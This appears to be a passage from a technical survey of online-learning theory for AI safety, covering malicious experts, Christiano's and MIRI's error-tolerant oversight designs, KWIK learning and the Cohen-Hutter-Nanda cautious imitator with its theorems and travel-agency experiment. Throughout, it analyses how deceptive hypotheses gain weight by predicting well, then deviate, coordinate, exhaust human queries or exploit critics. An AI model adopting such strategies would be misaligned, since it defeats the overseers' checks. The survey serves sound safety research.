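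If the honest expert is right 90% of the time and the factor is 1/2, this strategy raises the learner's average loss from 0.1 to 0.115. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise the long-run average loss above 1 - r², which is 0.19 here. Like Christiano's predictor, the malicious expert gains influence by being right when the honest expert is wrong.

For a game of N rounds, Etesami and colleagues show how to compute the malicious expert's best strategy in time proportional to N³. In their simulations, this strategy's advantage over plans fixed in advance grows with the length of the game. The advantage depends on the expert knowing the answers. If the expert has no information about them, its best strategy is to guess at random.

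The learner can defend itself by making smaller updates over time. Bayraktar and colleagues consider Hedge's update with a learning rate of √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t. The average loss then returns to 1 - r, whatever the malicious expert does. Over a million rounds, the learner loses at most about 1,180 more than the honest expert, whereas a learner with a fixed factor of 1/2 loses about 15,000 more against the simple strategy above. But the learner becomes slow to react. By round 10,000, it takes about 29 lies to halve the malicious expert's odds.

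This defence works because the standard regret bounds hold for any set of experts, as *Robust Online Learning* (2026) emphasizes. The paper also cites a bound that depends on the best expert's loss. If the best of N experts has a total loss of at most L, a suitably tuned learner's expected loss exceeds L by at most a constant multiple of √(L × log N) + log N. If the honest expert never errs, the extra loss stays below a fixed limit over time, much as in the deterministic case for Bayesian mixtures.

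### Other kinds of adversary

Later work varies the adversary's powers and aims. In *Prediction against a limited adversary* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang, 2020), the adversary can take over a different expert in each round, chosen without seeing the outcomes, and decide whether that expert will be right or wrong. The learner knows how reliable each expert normally is and plays the best possible strategy, not a fixed algorithm. The paper measures regret over M rounds in units of √M and finds that the long-run result can change sharply if the learner is compared partly with the average expert instead of only with the best one.

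Another approach limits the total amount of interference. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020), the experts' losses are random, but an adversary alters the figures that the learner sees. The regret has a limit that does not depend on the number of rounds. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proves that the best achievable regret is of order

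log N / Δ + √(C × log N / Δ)

Δ is the gap between the best expert and the others, and C is the amount of corruption. Quadrupling C at most doubles the second term. The result applies only if the corruption is limited, but a malicious expert can lie in any number of rounds.

Some researchers study experts that want influence but do not care about causing harm. Their behaviour resembles that of a deceptive hypothesis before its first deviation. Such an expert might misreport its beliefs to make the learner more likely to select it. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), earlier work showed that an algorithm with regret of order √(T × ln N) over T rounds with N experts gives them no reason to misreport by more than about 1/√T.

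*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) entirely removes experts' incentive to misreport, even when they plan many rounds ahead. For each past round, its algorithm picks one expert at random and penalizes it with a probability that rises with its loss in that round. The expert with the fewest penalties makes the next prediction. An expert strictly maximizes its chance of being selected in any future round by reporting honestly, provided that it regards the rounds as independent.

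The regret is of order √(T × N), up to a logarithmic factor. For a million experts, √N is 1,000, while √(ln N) is 3.7, so exact truthfulness may make regret too high for large classes of hypotheses. It also would not stop a deceptive hypothesis, because the guarantee holds for experts that care only about being selected, and a deceptive hypothesis seeks selection so that it can later make a false prediction that serves its own ends.

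### When a single error can do unlimited harm

The main weakness of all these limits, as noted for the theorems about decisions, is that they limit the total harm only if the harm from each error has a maximum. If one wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe, even a limit of one error would not rule it out.

A deceptive hypothesis can also cause all its error in a single round. With starting odds of 2^100, one deviation with q = 0 makes the mixture assign a probability of about 2^-100 to the true outcome, a log loss of 69.3. Fifty deviations with q = 1/4 produce about the same total loss, so a bound on total log loss does not distinguish between the two cases. If several deceptive hypotheses deviate at different times, the same bound covers their combined loss, but they can force many more queries from a learner that asks for help.

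A deceptive hypothesis loses weight after it deviates, but this protects only later decisions. The protection is therefore most useful in low-stakes settings, where the learner can recover from any single error. If the hypothesis needs only one successful deviation, losing weight afterward does not hinder it.

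## Christiano and MIRI, 2015 to 2017: designs that tolerate a few adversarial errors

Between 2015 and 2017, Paul Christiano and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to build AI safety proposals around learners with bounded total error. Such a learner may still fail a few times, possibly at the worst moments, so the system around it has to survive those failures. Much of this work appeared only in blog posts, and it left several of its main problems open.

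### Online guarantees as a working assumption

Christiano wanted to prove conditional claims, such as that anyone with an AI that predicts well could use it to build a safe system. Such a proof needs an exact definition of "predicts well". *Online guarantees and AI control*, a post from Christiano's blog on the wiki Arbital, compares two definitions. Under a batch guarantee, a learner trained on enough examples from one distribution predicts new examples from that distribution almost as well as the best predictor in a comparison class. Under an online guarantee, the learner has low regret on any sequence of data.

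Christiano preferred the online version because the data a system encounters after training usually differ from its training data, which makes a batch guarantee nearly impossible to apply rigorously. The size of the regret depends on whether the learner can evaluate a strategy without using it. In prediction, each outcome shows how well every predictor would have done, so the regret grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, which is about 14 for a million predictors. An agent that has to try a strategy to learn its value typically has regret linear in the size of the class.

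An online guarantee also requires feedback. Christiano was sceptical of plans to train a system on questions with known answers and then trust it on questions that nobody can answer. Many models fit such training data, including one that predicts what people would say instead of what is true, and no later feedback would distinguish between them.

Christiano called this field "AI control", meaning work to ensure that AI systems try to do the right thing (Christiano 2016, *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*). Researchers now call it alignment.

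### Errors at the worst moments

*Handling adversarial errors* considers three responses to the errors that learners make after training. Researchers could replace supervised learning, understand it well enough to control when errors happen, or build systems that survive a small number of adversarial failures. Christiano favoured the last as the least demanding. Supervised learning worked too well to give up, and nobody was close to understanding it that well.

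A "small number" of errors can still mean many bad decisions, because the bound counts only the bad decisions that lower the learner's payoff. If the learner gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, it can make about 100 bad decisions for each mistake the bound counts.

Christiano illustrates the problem with one of his earlier proposals. Someone asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about the ranges 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if all three are consistent. The overseer then picks one of the two ranges at random and checks that answer the same way. After about 13 halvings, the question is whether a single number is prime, which a person can check by hand.

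If the learner never errs, all its answers must be correct. But suppose it believes that 1 is prime and is otherwise accurate. Its answer, the count for the whole range, is then off by one, yet every consistency check succeeds. Only a series of checks that ends at the number 1 exposes the error, and the chance of that is 1 in 8,000. The learner therefore gives about 8,000 wrong answers before its first correction, although they count as a single mistake in the bound.

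Christiano saw this as a real flaw in the design, because its training data rarely include the case that matters. A proof that a system tolerates adversarial errors would rule out this flaw and any similar flaws nobody has thought of.

He also gives two reasons why errors might actually be adversarial, though he calls both outlandish. One is that training might select models with their own goals. If aliens bred humans to solve problems, allowing one child for each problem solved, the humans might come to love solving problems but would care about other things too. If they learned that their answers affected the outside world, they might give a bad answer to escape. Training methods that keep whichever models perform well could select for similar behaviour.

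The other reason is that a Bayesian predictor may give some probability to the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation, which looks like the ordinary world until the simulators stop it or change the rules. If the predictor expects this to happen soon, it may behave strangely at that moment.

In both cases, the number of such errors is limited because each one reduces the influence of the hypothesis or model behind it. This requires that the predictor is not nearly certain of being in a simulation, that training can find an honest model, and that selection continues after deployment. Christiano left building learners with these properties for later, though he thought it might be the hardest part of the whole problem.

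### A second learner that raises objections

Random checks are slow to find rare errors. Christiano's follow-up Arbital article, *Handling errors with arguments*, uses a second learner to look for them. One learner proposes each action of a robot, and a critic may challenge the proposal. If the critic doesn't challenge it, the proposer gets a payoff of 1 and the critic gets 0. If the critic does, the two argue in front of a human, who gives the winner 1 and the loser -1. Other learners watch for arguments that would manipulate the human.

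Christiano proves that if each learner's regret is at most R, compared with strategies that can defend good actions and expose bad ones, then the number of bad actions and the number of disputes are both at most a constant multiple of R. To eliminate the remaining bad actions, the system gives the critic R separate chances to challenge each proposal. Missing a bad proposal every time would then add R to the critic's regret, which is the bound on its total regret.

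Christiano suggests thinking of the critic as an ensemble. If R is 20, at least 5% of its members behave sensibly, while the others may do damage when an opportunity arises. Twenty random draws have a 64% chance of including at least one sensible member. An actual ensemble would need about 90 draws to raise this to 99%.

Christiano acknowledges that even 20 runs of the critic per decision would probably be too slow. A deeper problem is that R may grow with the number of decisions. The regret of a general reinforcement learner over T episodes grows as √T. With N decisions and R critic runs for each, T equals R × N, and solving R = √(R × N) gives R = N. The human would then have to settle every decision. Christiano expected the special structure of the problem to allow a smaller regret but did not prove this.

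The critic is also a learned system, so a capable proposer might find ways to exploit it. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) subjectively rates this risk as high for debate and similar forms of oversight, and low to medium for imitation learning.

### Choosing which questions to put to a human

A learner that imitates a human still has to find out where it imitates poorly. Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* presents this as an open problem. Each day, a predictor answers 100,000 questions as a human would, and the human has time to answer only one. A single unacceptable prediction makes the whole day bad. On any sequence of training data, the predictor's total log loss is at most 10 bits more than that of a predictor known to be good enough.

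If the human answers one random question each day, there may be a million bad days, or about 2,700 years. On a bad day, the predictor's excess loss over all 100,000 questions is at least one bit, so the average loss per question can be as low as 1/100,000 of a bit. At that rate, it takes 10 × 100,000, or a million, bad days to use up the 10 bits.

Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, because 10 bits of regret allow for 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely models. If each bad model is wrong about a different question, each answer from the human may eliminate only one model.

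If the predictor is an explicit mixture and good models have at least a thousandth of the weight, a known method limits the number of bad days to about 1,000. Each day, the human answers the question on which the models disagree most. But a neural network doesn't contain a list of models to compare. Its uncertainty is a poor substitute for disagreement between models, since it can be uncertain about a question only because people answer it inconsistently. The learner needs an estimate of how much better a good predictor would do, and Christiano had no way to get one from the predictor's outputs.

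In a harder version, there is a question for every string of up to 100 bits, such as how many 100-bit primes begin with that string. The human answers the question for a string by asking the system about the two strings that extend it by one bit. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 questions, and an absurd answer to any of them can spoil the answers that depend on it, including the final one. Christiano wrote that an impossibility result here would be a real challenge to his plan of building a powerful system from many imitated human steps.

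### Taylor's scheme for a mixture of good and bad predictors

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, saw a danger in always asking the human the most contentious question. A malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question that would cause harm when asked. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* notes that even without malice, active learning can lead to "weird" questions that teach the learner little.

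*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* therefore considers only questions that arise in ordinary use. The system has n predictors, one of which is good, but it doesn't know which. The others may be arbitrarily bad. For each new question, the system does the following:

1. It compares the answers of the predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If these answers roughly agree, it gives the consensus answer.
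3. If they differ significantly, it asks the human, passes on the human's answer and updates the predictors' scores.

Suppose there are four predictors, A is the good one, and one wrong answer is enough to exclude a predictor.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | The system answers yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | The human answers no, which excludes C |
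| 3 | yes | no | – | no | The human answers yes, which excludes B and D |
| 4 | no | – | – | – | The system answers no |

A majority vote would have given the wrong answer to question 3. Here, bad predictors can't determine the answer by outnumbering the good one, because a single disagreement causes a query. Each query excludes at least one bad predictor, so there can be at most n - 1 queries.

Real predictions are probabilities, and one answer doesn't show that a probability was wrong. For this case, Taylor hoped to prove that the number of queries is not much more than linear in n.

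Bad predictors can still choose when the queries occur, and they may pick a moment when waiting would be harmful. Taylor's partial solution is to predict which questions will come up and ask the human about contentious ones in advance. The search for these questions must be weak and must not examine the predictors' internals. Otherwise, a malicious predictor could again show the human a carefully designed question.

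### Learners that know what they know

Taylor's scheme closely resembles KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) for learners whose actions affect the examples they see. In each round, an adversary picks an input, and the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. A run fails if any answer the learner gives is more than ε from the truth. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" responses (queries) must have a fixed limit.

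With a finite class and no noise, the learner can answer only when all remaining hypotheses agree, as in the table, so it needs at most H - 1 queries for H hypotheses. In an example from Li and colleagues, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. An owner who never guesses needs at most 379 queries to learn when fights will happen, while one who guesses with the majority of the remaining pairs makes at most 8 errors. Requiring zero errors replaces a limit on errors that is logarithmic in H with a limit on queries that is linear in H.

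For some classes, no better bound is possible. In the earlier example of a million hypotheses that each answer "yes" for a single item, a learner that answers "no" until its first error makes at most one error, but a KWIK learner may need 999,999 queries.

Noise adds to the cost. Suppose two predictors give probabilities that always differ by 0.2, and one of them is accurate. The proof by Li and colleagues requires about 920 queries to identify the accurate one with 99% confidence. For k predictors of yes-or-no answers, the limit on queries is of order

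(k / ε²) × ln(k / δ)

This is nearly linear in k, as Taylor hoped, but it assumes that at least one predictor is always accurate to within ε/4.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that allowing even one error greatly reduces the number of queries. With a million hypotheses and no noise, their learner follows the majority if fewer than 1,000 hypotheses disagree, and otherwise asks. Each query excludes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner makes at most 1,000 queries before its first error. An error rules out the majority and leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses. The learner then stops guessing and needs fewer than 1,000 more queries. In general, with H hypotheses, allowing k errors reduces the limit on queries to (k + 1) × H^(1/(k + 1)).

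| Errors allowed, with a million hypotheses | Maximum number of queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

This is an excellent trade if each error does limited harm, but if one error can be catastrophic, deceptive hypotheses could make the single permitted error a catastrophic one.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

In MIRI's 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues aim for systems that eventually make "zero significant mistakes". The first of their eight topics is inductive ambiguity identification, where the goal is a learner that recognizes when its training data do not determine the right answer and asks a human only then.

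Their illustration is a well-known parable about a neural network trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would ask for help when it first saw an American tank in sunshine.

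Taylor and colleagues explain why KWIK was not ready for this task. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few variables. The guarantees also depend on realizability. A version that partly relaxes this assumption may need exponentially many labels in the number of variables, even for linear rules.

Most active-learning results assumed either a very simple hypothesis class or data from a fixed distribution. The distribution may change if, for example, an enemy learns about a tank detector and starts disguising its tanks. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one, say, 95% of the time. That is too low if a single error could do great harm. The method also requires the data to be nearly as regular as independent draws from one distribution.

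The agenda also suggests looking for ambiguity without a list of hypotheses, as in Christiano's active-learning problem. A system could have a single joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. It might be enough for a good distribution to make up some fraction of the joint distribution.

### Corrections to the learner's own predictions

Taylor next wrote a series of posts on online learning. In *Online Learning 1*, the experts are rules for correcting the learner's prediction. Suppose one expert multiplies every probability by 0.9 to correct for overconfidence, while another moves every probability a fifth of the way towards 1. If both have equal weight, the learner predicts 0.667, because the two corrections then cancel. The first expert would lower the prediction to 0.6 and the second would raise it to 0.733. After each round, the learner shifts weight towards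 the expert whose correction would have produced the lower loss.

For continuous corrections and convex losses, the regret against each expert grows only as √T over T rounds, so no correction in the set can keep improving the predictions by much. The learner thus competes with modifications of itself, which is a version of the comparison Christiano wanted for predictors that earn "points" on trivial details. But finding a prediction that the experts leave unchanged can be computationally intractable, even approximately. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour had published a very similar method in 2007 for linear corrections, which make the calculation easy.

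### Learning to avoid catastrophes

A regret of √T is not very reassuring if the loss in one round can be 10^20 times the loss in another. In May 2016, Christiano proposed a model of learning with catastrophes in which the learner practises on imaginary situations. A judge can label any record of observations and actions as catastrophic, even if the events never happened. Before each real episode, a search runs the learner in every possible environment. If the search finds a catastrophe, the learner trains on that record with a reward of -1, and the search begins again. The real episode starts only once the search finds no catastrophes.

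This process eventually ends if the learner is competent and some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. But the number of possible observation sequences to search grows exponentially with their length, reaching about 10^30 for 100 yes-or-no observations. A practical version would use a second learner to look for dangerous situations, which is a form of adversarial training, and it might miss some. The judge would also have to recognize harmful actions that look innocent, so Christiano thought a powerful system would need humans assisted by AI as its judge. And if the judge considers only outcomes, no policy may be safe, because some environments could produce a disaster whatever the learner does.

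Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried adversarial training in 2022, with text in which someone gets hurt as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler explains that a classifier filtered a text generator's output, and he credits Christiano with separating catastrophe prevention from the oversight of low-stakes decisions. The initial classifier failed on about 0.003% of ordinary samples, so finding one failure by random sampling would have taken about 30,000 labels. People using special search tools found one about every 13 minutes.

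*Online Learning 2* replaces Christiano's exhaustive search with a guess about where catastrophes occur. The learner chooses among several policies. Each policy's payoff is its reward minus p/τ, where p is its risk of catastrophe and τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is 10^-20, a catastrophe cancels 10^20 units of reward. The learner first explores in simulation or under human review, where catastrophes do no damage, and then commits to one policy.

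Rare catastrophes would almost never show up in ordinary inputs, so the learner tests policies on inputs drawn from its guess about which ones cause catastrophes. The guess must contain a grain of truth, meaning that if an input accounts for some share of a policy's catastrophes, the guess must give it a probability of at least 1/a times that share. The amount of exploration then depends on a² rather than 1/τ. If a is 1,000 and τ is 10^-20, a² is only a million, while 1/τ is 10^20. Taylor thought that the exploration almost certainly didn't need to grow even as fast as a².

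The guess has to meet this condition for every policy, which may be very hard. The learner must also know the distribution of inputs it will face after training. Exploration is safe only if the AI can't escape the simulation.

A third model in the series drops the fixed distribution and the separate exploration phase. An adversary chooses the rewards and risks in each round, and the learner randomly decides whether to act for real or only to explore. The learner needs estimates of how often to check for catastrophes. Each estimate may be too high but never too low, and their total must not be far above the ideal, which comes close to assuming that someone already knows where the dangers are.

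With high probability, the regret and the number of exploration rounds are both of order T^(5/6), whatever the risk tolerance. Ignoring constants, the learner would explore in 10% of rounds over a million rounds and 1% over a trillion. The hoped-for rate of T^(2/3) would reach 1% after a million rounds. The model also requires an option that never carries any risk. Many AI systems can meet this requirement by doing nothing, but a self-driving car in traffic cannot.

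## The Cohen, Hutter and Nanda imitator, which asks when its models disagree

Taylor wanted a system that asks a human whenever its credible predictors disagree, but had no proof for probabilistic predictions. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues proved bounds for a learner of this kind, which imitates a demonstrator whose choices may be partly random. Each of its hypotheses is a model of the demonstrator, and the learner assigns each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns it. When the hypotheses disagree, these minimum probabilities sum to less than 1, and the learner asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

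Earlier theory of imitation learning covered only tasks that restart, such as driving with a new car after each crash. Cohen and colleagues allow tasks that never restart. One of their examples is a sales representative who emails potential clients and can't restart a relationship with any of them. In such tasks, one wrong action can lead to situations the demonstrator would never have met, where earlier training data are of little use. The learner therefore has no separate training phase and can ask for help at any time, though it does so less and less.

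### The algorithm

Before the first round, the designers choose a prior weight for each hypothesis and a number α between 0 and 1, which sets how cautious the learner is. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner calculates the posterior weight of each hypothesis, using only the rounds in which the demonstrator chose the action. The actions it chose by itself are no evidence about the demonstrator.
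2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and selects a top set. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it.
3. For each action a, it finds m(a), the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to a. It takes action a by itself with exactly this probability.
4. With the leftover probability θ, which is 1 minus the sum of all the m(a), it makes a query, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

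If d(a) is the demonstrator's probability of choosing a, the total probability that a happens is m(a) + θ × d(a).

The hypothesis ranked nth can't have more than 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so the top set never has more than 1/α members. A smaller α admits more hypotheses, which lowers the minimums and leads to more queries.

### One round by hand

Suppose the demonstrator approves or refuses payment requests, α is 0.05, and the learner has three hypotheses.

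| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of approving | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mistaken | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Minimum over the top set | | 0.10 | 0.05 |

To find the top set, the learner divides each weight by the running total, which gives 0.6/0.6 = 1, 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and 0.1/1 = 0.1. All three hypotheses are in the top set because these values are above 0.05. The learner approves by itself with probability 0.10, refuses by itself with probability 0.05 and asks with probability 0.85.

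When asked, the demonstrator approves 10% of the time, so the total probability of approval is 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.185. An ordinary mixture would approve with probability 0.73, and MAP prediction would approve with probability 0.95.

Suppose the learner queries the demonstrator, who refuses. The weights change to 0.11, 0.56 and 0.33, and all three hypotheses remain in the top set. If the next request is similar and the demonstrator refuses again, the weights become 0.01, 0.48 and 0.51. The deceptive hypothesis falls below the threshold and leaves the top set. The minimum probability that the top set assigns to refusing then rises from 0.05 to 0.50, and the probability of a query falls to 0.40.

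With α = 0.2, the true hypothesis would have been outside the top set from the start. The learner would then have approved the first request by itself with probability 0.50.

### Why a deceptive hypothesis cannot act alone

As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, m(a) can't exceed d(a), because the minimum includes the demonstrator's real probability. The total probability of an action is therefore at most

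(1 + θ) × d(a)

If the demonstrator would never take an action, the learner never takes it either, even if deceptive hypotheses hold 99% of the weight and all favour it. A hypothesis in the top set can block an action by giving it a low probability, but cannot force the learner to take one.

This veto still gives a deceptive hypothesis some influence. In the example, the veto lowered the probability of refusing and so raised the probability of approval from 0.10 to 0.185. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen says that when α is low enough, the best option left to a deceptive hypothesis is to shift probability between actions that the demonstrator might really take. Since θ is at most 1, the shift can at most double an action's probability in a single round, but small shifts accumulate. If the three hypotheses all stayed in the top set with the same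 predictions, the chance of five approvals in a row would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 4,600.

A commenter in the same discussion suggests that deceptive hypotheses might cooperate by all copying the true hypothesis until it drops out of the top set, then deviating together. Copying cannot push it out, because Bayes' rule leaves their weights relative to it unchanged. The plan therefore works only if α was too high to begin with, or if the demonstrator's random choices happen to favour the rivals. Deceptive hypotheses could also deviate at different times to use up the demonstrator's patience, and Christiano and Cohen disagree about how many queries this could force.

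### The five theorems

All five theorems assume realizability. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, A the number of possible actions, and

s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

Theorem 1 limits the queries. Over an endless run, the expected total of θ³ is at most s. This does not mean that the queries ever stop. If θ fell as 1/√t, for instance, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the learner would make about 2,000 queries in the first million rounds and would continue indefinitely. The theorem does imply that the expected number of queries in the first t rounds is at most

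t^(2/3) × s^(1/3)

so the share of rounds with a query tends to zero.

The cap depends on the true hypothesis being in the top set in every round, and Theorem 2 shows that this happens with probability at least 1 - α/w. By the martingale argument, the probability that the true hypothesis's posterior weight ever falls below α is at most α/w. While its weight is above α, it is in the top set, because the weights of all hypotheses sum to 1. In the payment example, α/w is one half, so α = 0.05 would be far too high for real use. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w.

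The next two theorems require α to be less than w. Theorem 3 says that the learner's own choices converge to the demonstrator's. In each round, add up the gaps between d(a) and m(a) over all actions. If the true hypothesis stays in the top set, the expected total of the cubes of these sums is at most

s / (1 - α/w)

The proof is short, because the gaps in a round add up to exactly θ, and Theorem 1 already limits the cubes of θ.

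Theorem 4 compares whole histories. It also needs a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness: the environment and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it. Given that the true hypothesis stays in the top set, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the history that the learner produces over t rounds and the one that the demonstrator would have produced is at most

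s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 - α/w)² - ln(1 - α/w)

This tends to zero when divided by t. The direction of the divergence allows some events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the learner would cause.

Theorem 5 is about bad events and also assumes fairness. Let p be the probability that a bad event happens within t rounds if the demonstrator always acts. Let P be the probability that it happens with the learner in charge and the true hypothesis in the top set throughout. With y = t² × s / (27p), the theorem states that

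P ≤ t² × s / (ln y - 3 ln ln(1 + y^(1/3)))³

As p shrinks towards zero, so does P, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³.

Earlier theorems on imitation assumed a maximum loss, as did the theorems about decisions with a Bayesian mixture. Theorem 5 instead bounds the probability of an event regardless of how much harm it does. Cohen and colleagues consider this the right form of guarantee because people keep the worst events very unlikely. A demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason for never doing something.

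### How the proof works

To prove Theorem 1, Cohen and colleagues show that every hypothesis in the top set comes to predict like the true one. They start with ordinary prediction, in which the learner sees every outcome, and consider a predictor that averages only the n hypotheses with the highest posterior weights. With n = 1, this is MAP prediction.

For any n, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected total squared error of this predictor is at most 6/w + 3. The proof is complicated by the fact that the n leading hypotheses change over time, and different outcomes would favour different leaders. If the leaders are chosen afresh for each possible next outcome, their combined probability summed over those outcomes can exceed its current value. But the expected total of these excesses, each measured relative to the current value, is at most 1/w. The leaders' combined probability is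 always at least the true hypothesis's contribution and never exceeds the full mixture's probability. Poland and Hutter used the same method for n = 1.

The next step isolates a single hypothesis. The average of the first n hypotheses is a weighted average of the nth hypothesis and the average of the first n - 1. If the averages of the first n - 1 and the first n are both close to the truth, and the nth hypothesis has a large enough share of the weight, then the nth hypothesis must be close to the truth too. For example, if its share is one tenth, the average of the first n - 1 is exactly right, and adding the nth moves the prediction by 0.01, then the nth hypothesis is off by 0.1.

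In general, a share of at least α magnifies the errors by a factor of up to 1/α, and their squares by up to 1/α². There are at most 1/α hypotheses in the top set, which contributes another factor of 1/α. This is where the α³ in the theorems comes from. With the constants included, the expected total squared error of all the hypotheses in the top set is at most

(2/α²) × (1/α) × 2 × (6/w + 3) = (24/w + 12) / α³

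If every hypothesis in the top set predicts almost like the demonstrator, the lowest probabilities they give to each action sum to almost 1, which leaves little probability for queries. Combining the errors for the A actions multiplies the bound on the squared query probability by A.

The learner sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. The argument so far assumes that it sees every choice. Correcting for this gives each squared leftover θ² a weight of θ, so the theorem bounds the sum of θ³ instead of θ².

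Theorem 5 also requires applying the cap in each of t rounds, which shows that the learner multiplies the probability of any given history by at most the product of all the factors 1 + θ. But Theorem 1 limits θ only on average, and a bad event might consist of exactly those unlucky histories in which the learner keeps asking. The rarer the event, the more unusual its histories can be. Cohen and colleagues therefore have no useful limit on the ratio P/p and obtain only the logarithmic bound above.

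### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four features give twelve probabilities, and therefore 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses. In each round, at most one client asks for a recommendation. If nobody asks, every hypothesis predicts that the demonstrator does nothing.

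A client quits if some other set of four probabilities explains the past recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own set does. One wrong recommendation can be enough to make a client quit. For example, a client who always requires a Michelin star leaves the first time a recommendation doesn't specify one.

With α = 10^-14, the learner queried the demonstrator 487 ± 53 times in 32,768 rounds, over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit in any run. About three eighths of the rounds involve a request, so the learner queried the demonstrator on roughly 4% of requests.

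One run illustrates the learner's caution. After 1,000 rounds, the demonstrator would have chosen a certain combination of features for the second client with probability 0.222. Hypotheses in the top set gave this combination probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, so the learner would choose it by itself with probability 0.111.

A rough calculation explains the number of queries. To exclude a hypothesis that confuses 1/3 with 2/3 for one feature, the learner must reduce that hypothesis's odds against the true one to about 10^-14, or by 46.5 bits. Each answer changes the odds by one bit, in the right direction two thirds of the time, so the average gain is a third of a bit. This takes about 140 queries per client, or 420 for all three. One answer tests hundreds of thousands of wrong hypotheses at once, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Halving α would add about nine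 queries but would multiply the limit in Theorem 1 by eight.

The experiment does not test against deception, because all the rival hypotheses have fixed probabilities and none of them predicts well for a while before deviating.

### The theorems applied to the experiment

The theorems guarantee far less than the experiment achieved. The learner has 17 possible actions, consisting of 16 combinations of features and doing nothing. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, 1/w is 531,441, and

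s = 17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10^42 ≈ 2.2 × 10^50

No θ exceeds 1, so the sum of θ³ over 32,768 rounds can't exceed 32,768 even if the learner asks every time. The limit on queries becomes informative only after more than 10^50 rounds. Choosing a larger α doesn't solve the problem, because s would be about 3 × 10^25 even with α equal to w, where Theorem 2 no longer guarantees anything.

Theorem 5 limits P to less than 1 only if p, the event's probability with the demonstrator in charge, is below exp(-(t² × s)^(1/3)). Here t² × s is about 2.3 × 10^59, and its cube root is 6.2 × 10^19, so p must be below about exp(-6.2 × 10^19). Limiting P to 1% would require an exponent more than four times as large.

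A cruder argument gives a much better bound in this case. Since θ is at most 1, each round can at most double the probability of a history, so P is at most 2^32,768 × p. This bound is informative when p is below about 10^-9,864. That threshold is far higher than the one from Theorem 5, but estimates of real risks are far above both.

The guarantee is strong for actions that the demonstrator would never take. The probability that the true hypothesis ever leaves the top set is at most 5.3 × 10^-9 (Theorem 2). While the true hypothesis remains in the set, the cap rules out any action that this hypothesis assigns probability zero. The learner therefore has at most about a five-in-a-billion chance of ever omitting the Michelin star for a client who always requires one.

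The cap is also useful if the demonstrator is very reliable in every possible situation. Suppose the probability that the demonstrator takes a catastrophic action is never more than ε in any round, whatever has happened before. Then the learner's probability is at most 2ε per round while the true hypothesis is in the top set. Over t rounds, the total risk is at most

2εt + α/w

With ε = 10^-9 and the experiment's settings, this is about 7 in 100,000. The assumption is stronger than Theorem 5's, which only requires the bad event to be rare in situations the demonstrator's own actions would lead to. A person who is careful in familiar situations may be less careful in the strange ones a learner could create.

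### Caveats and pre-training

Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing. Since α must be less than w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, so each extra bit in the length of the true hypothesis multiplies s by at least about 16. With a 20-bit true hypothesis and two actions, s is at least 6 × 10^25, while the total error of an ordinary mixture is at most 13.9.

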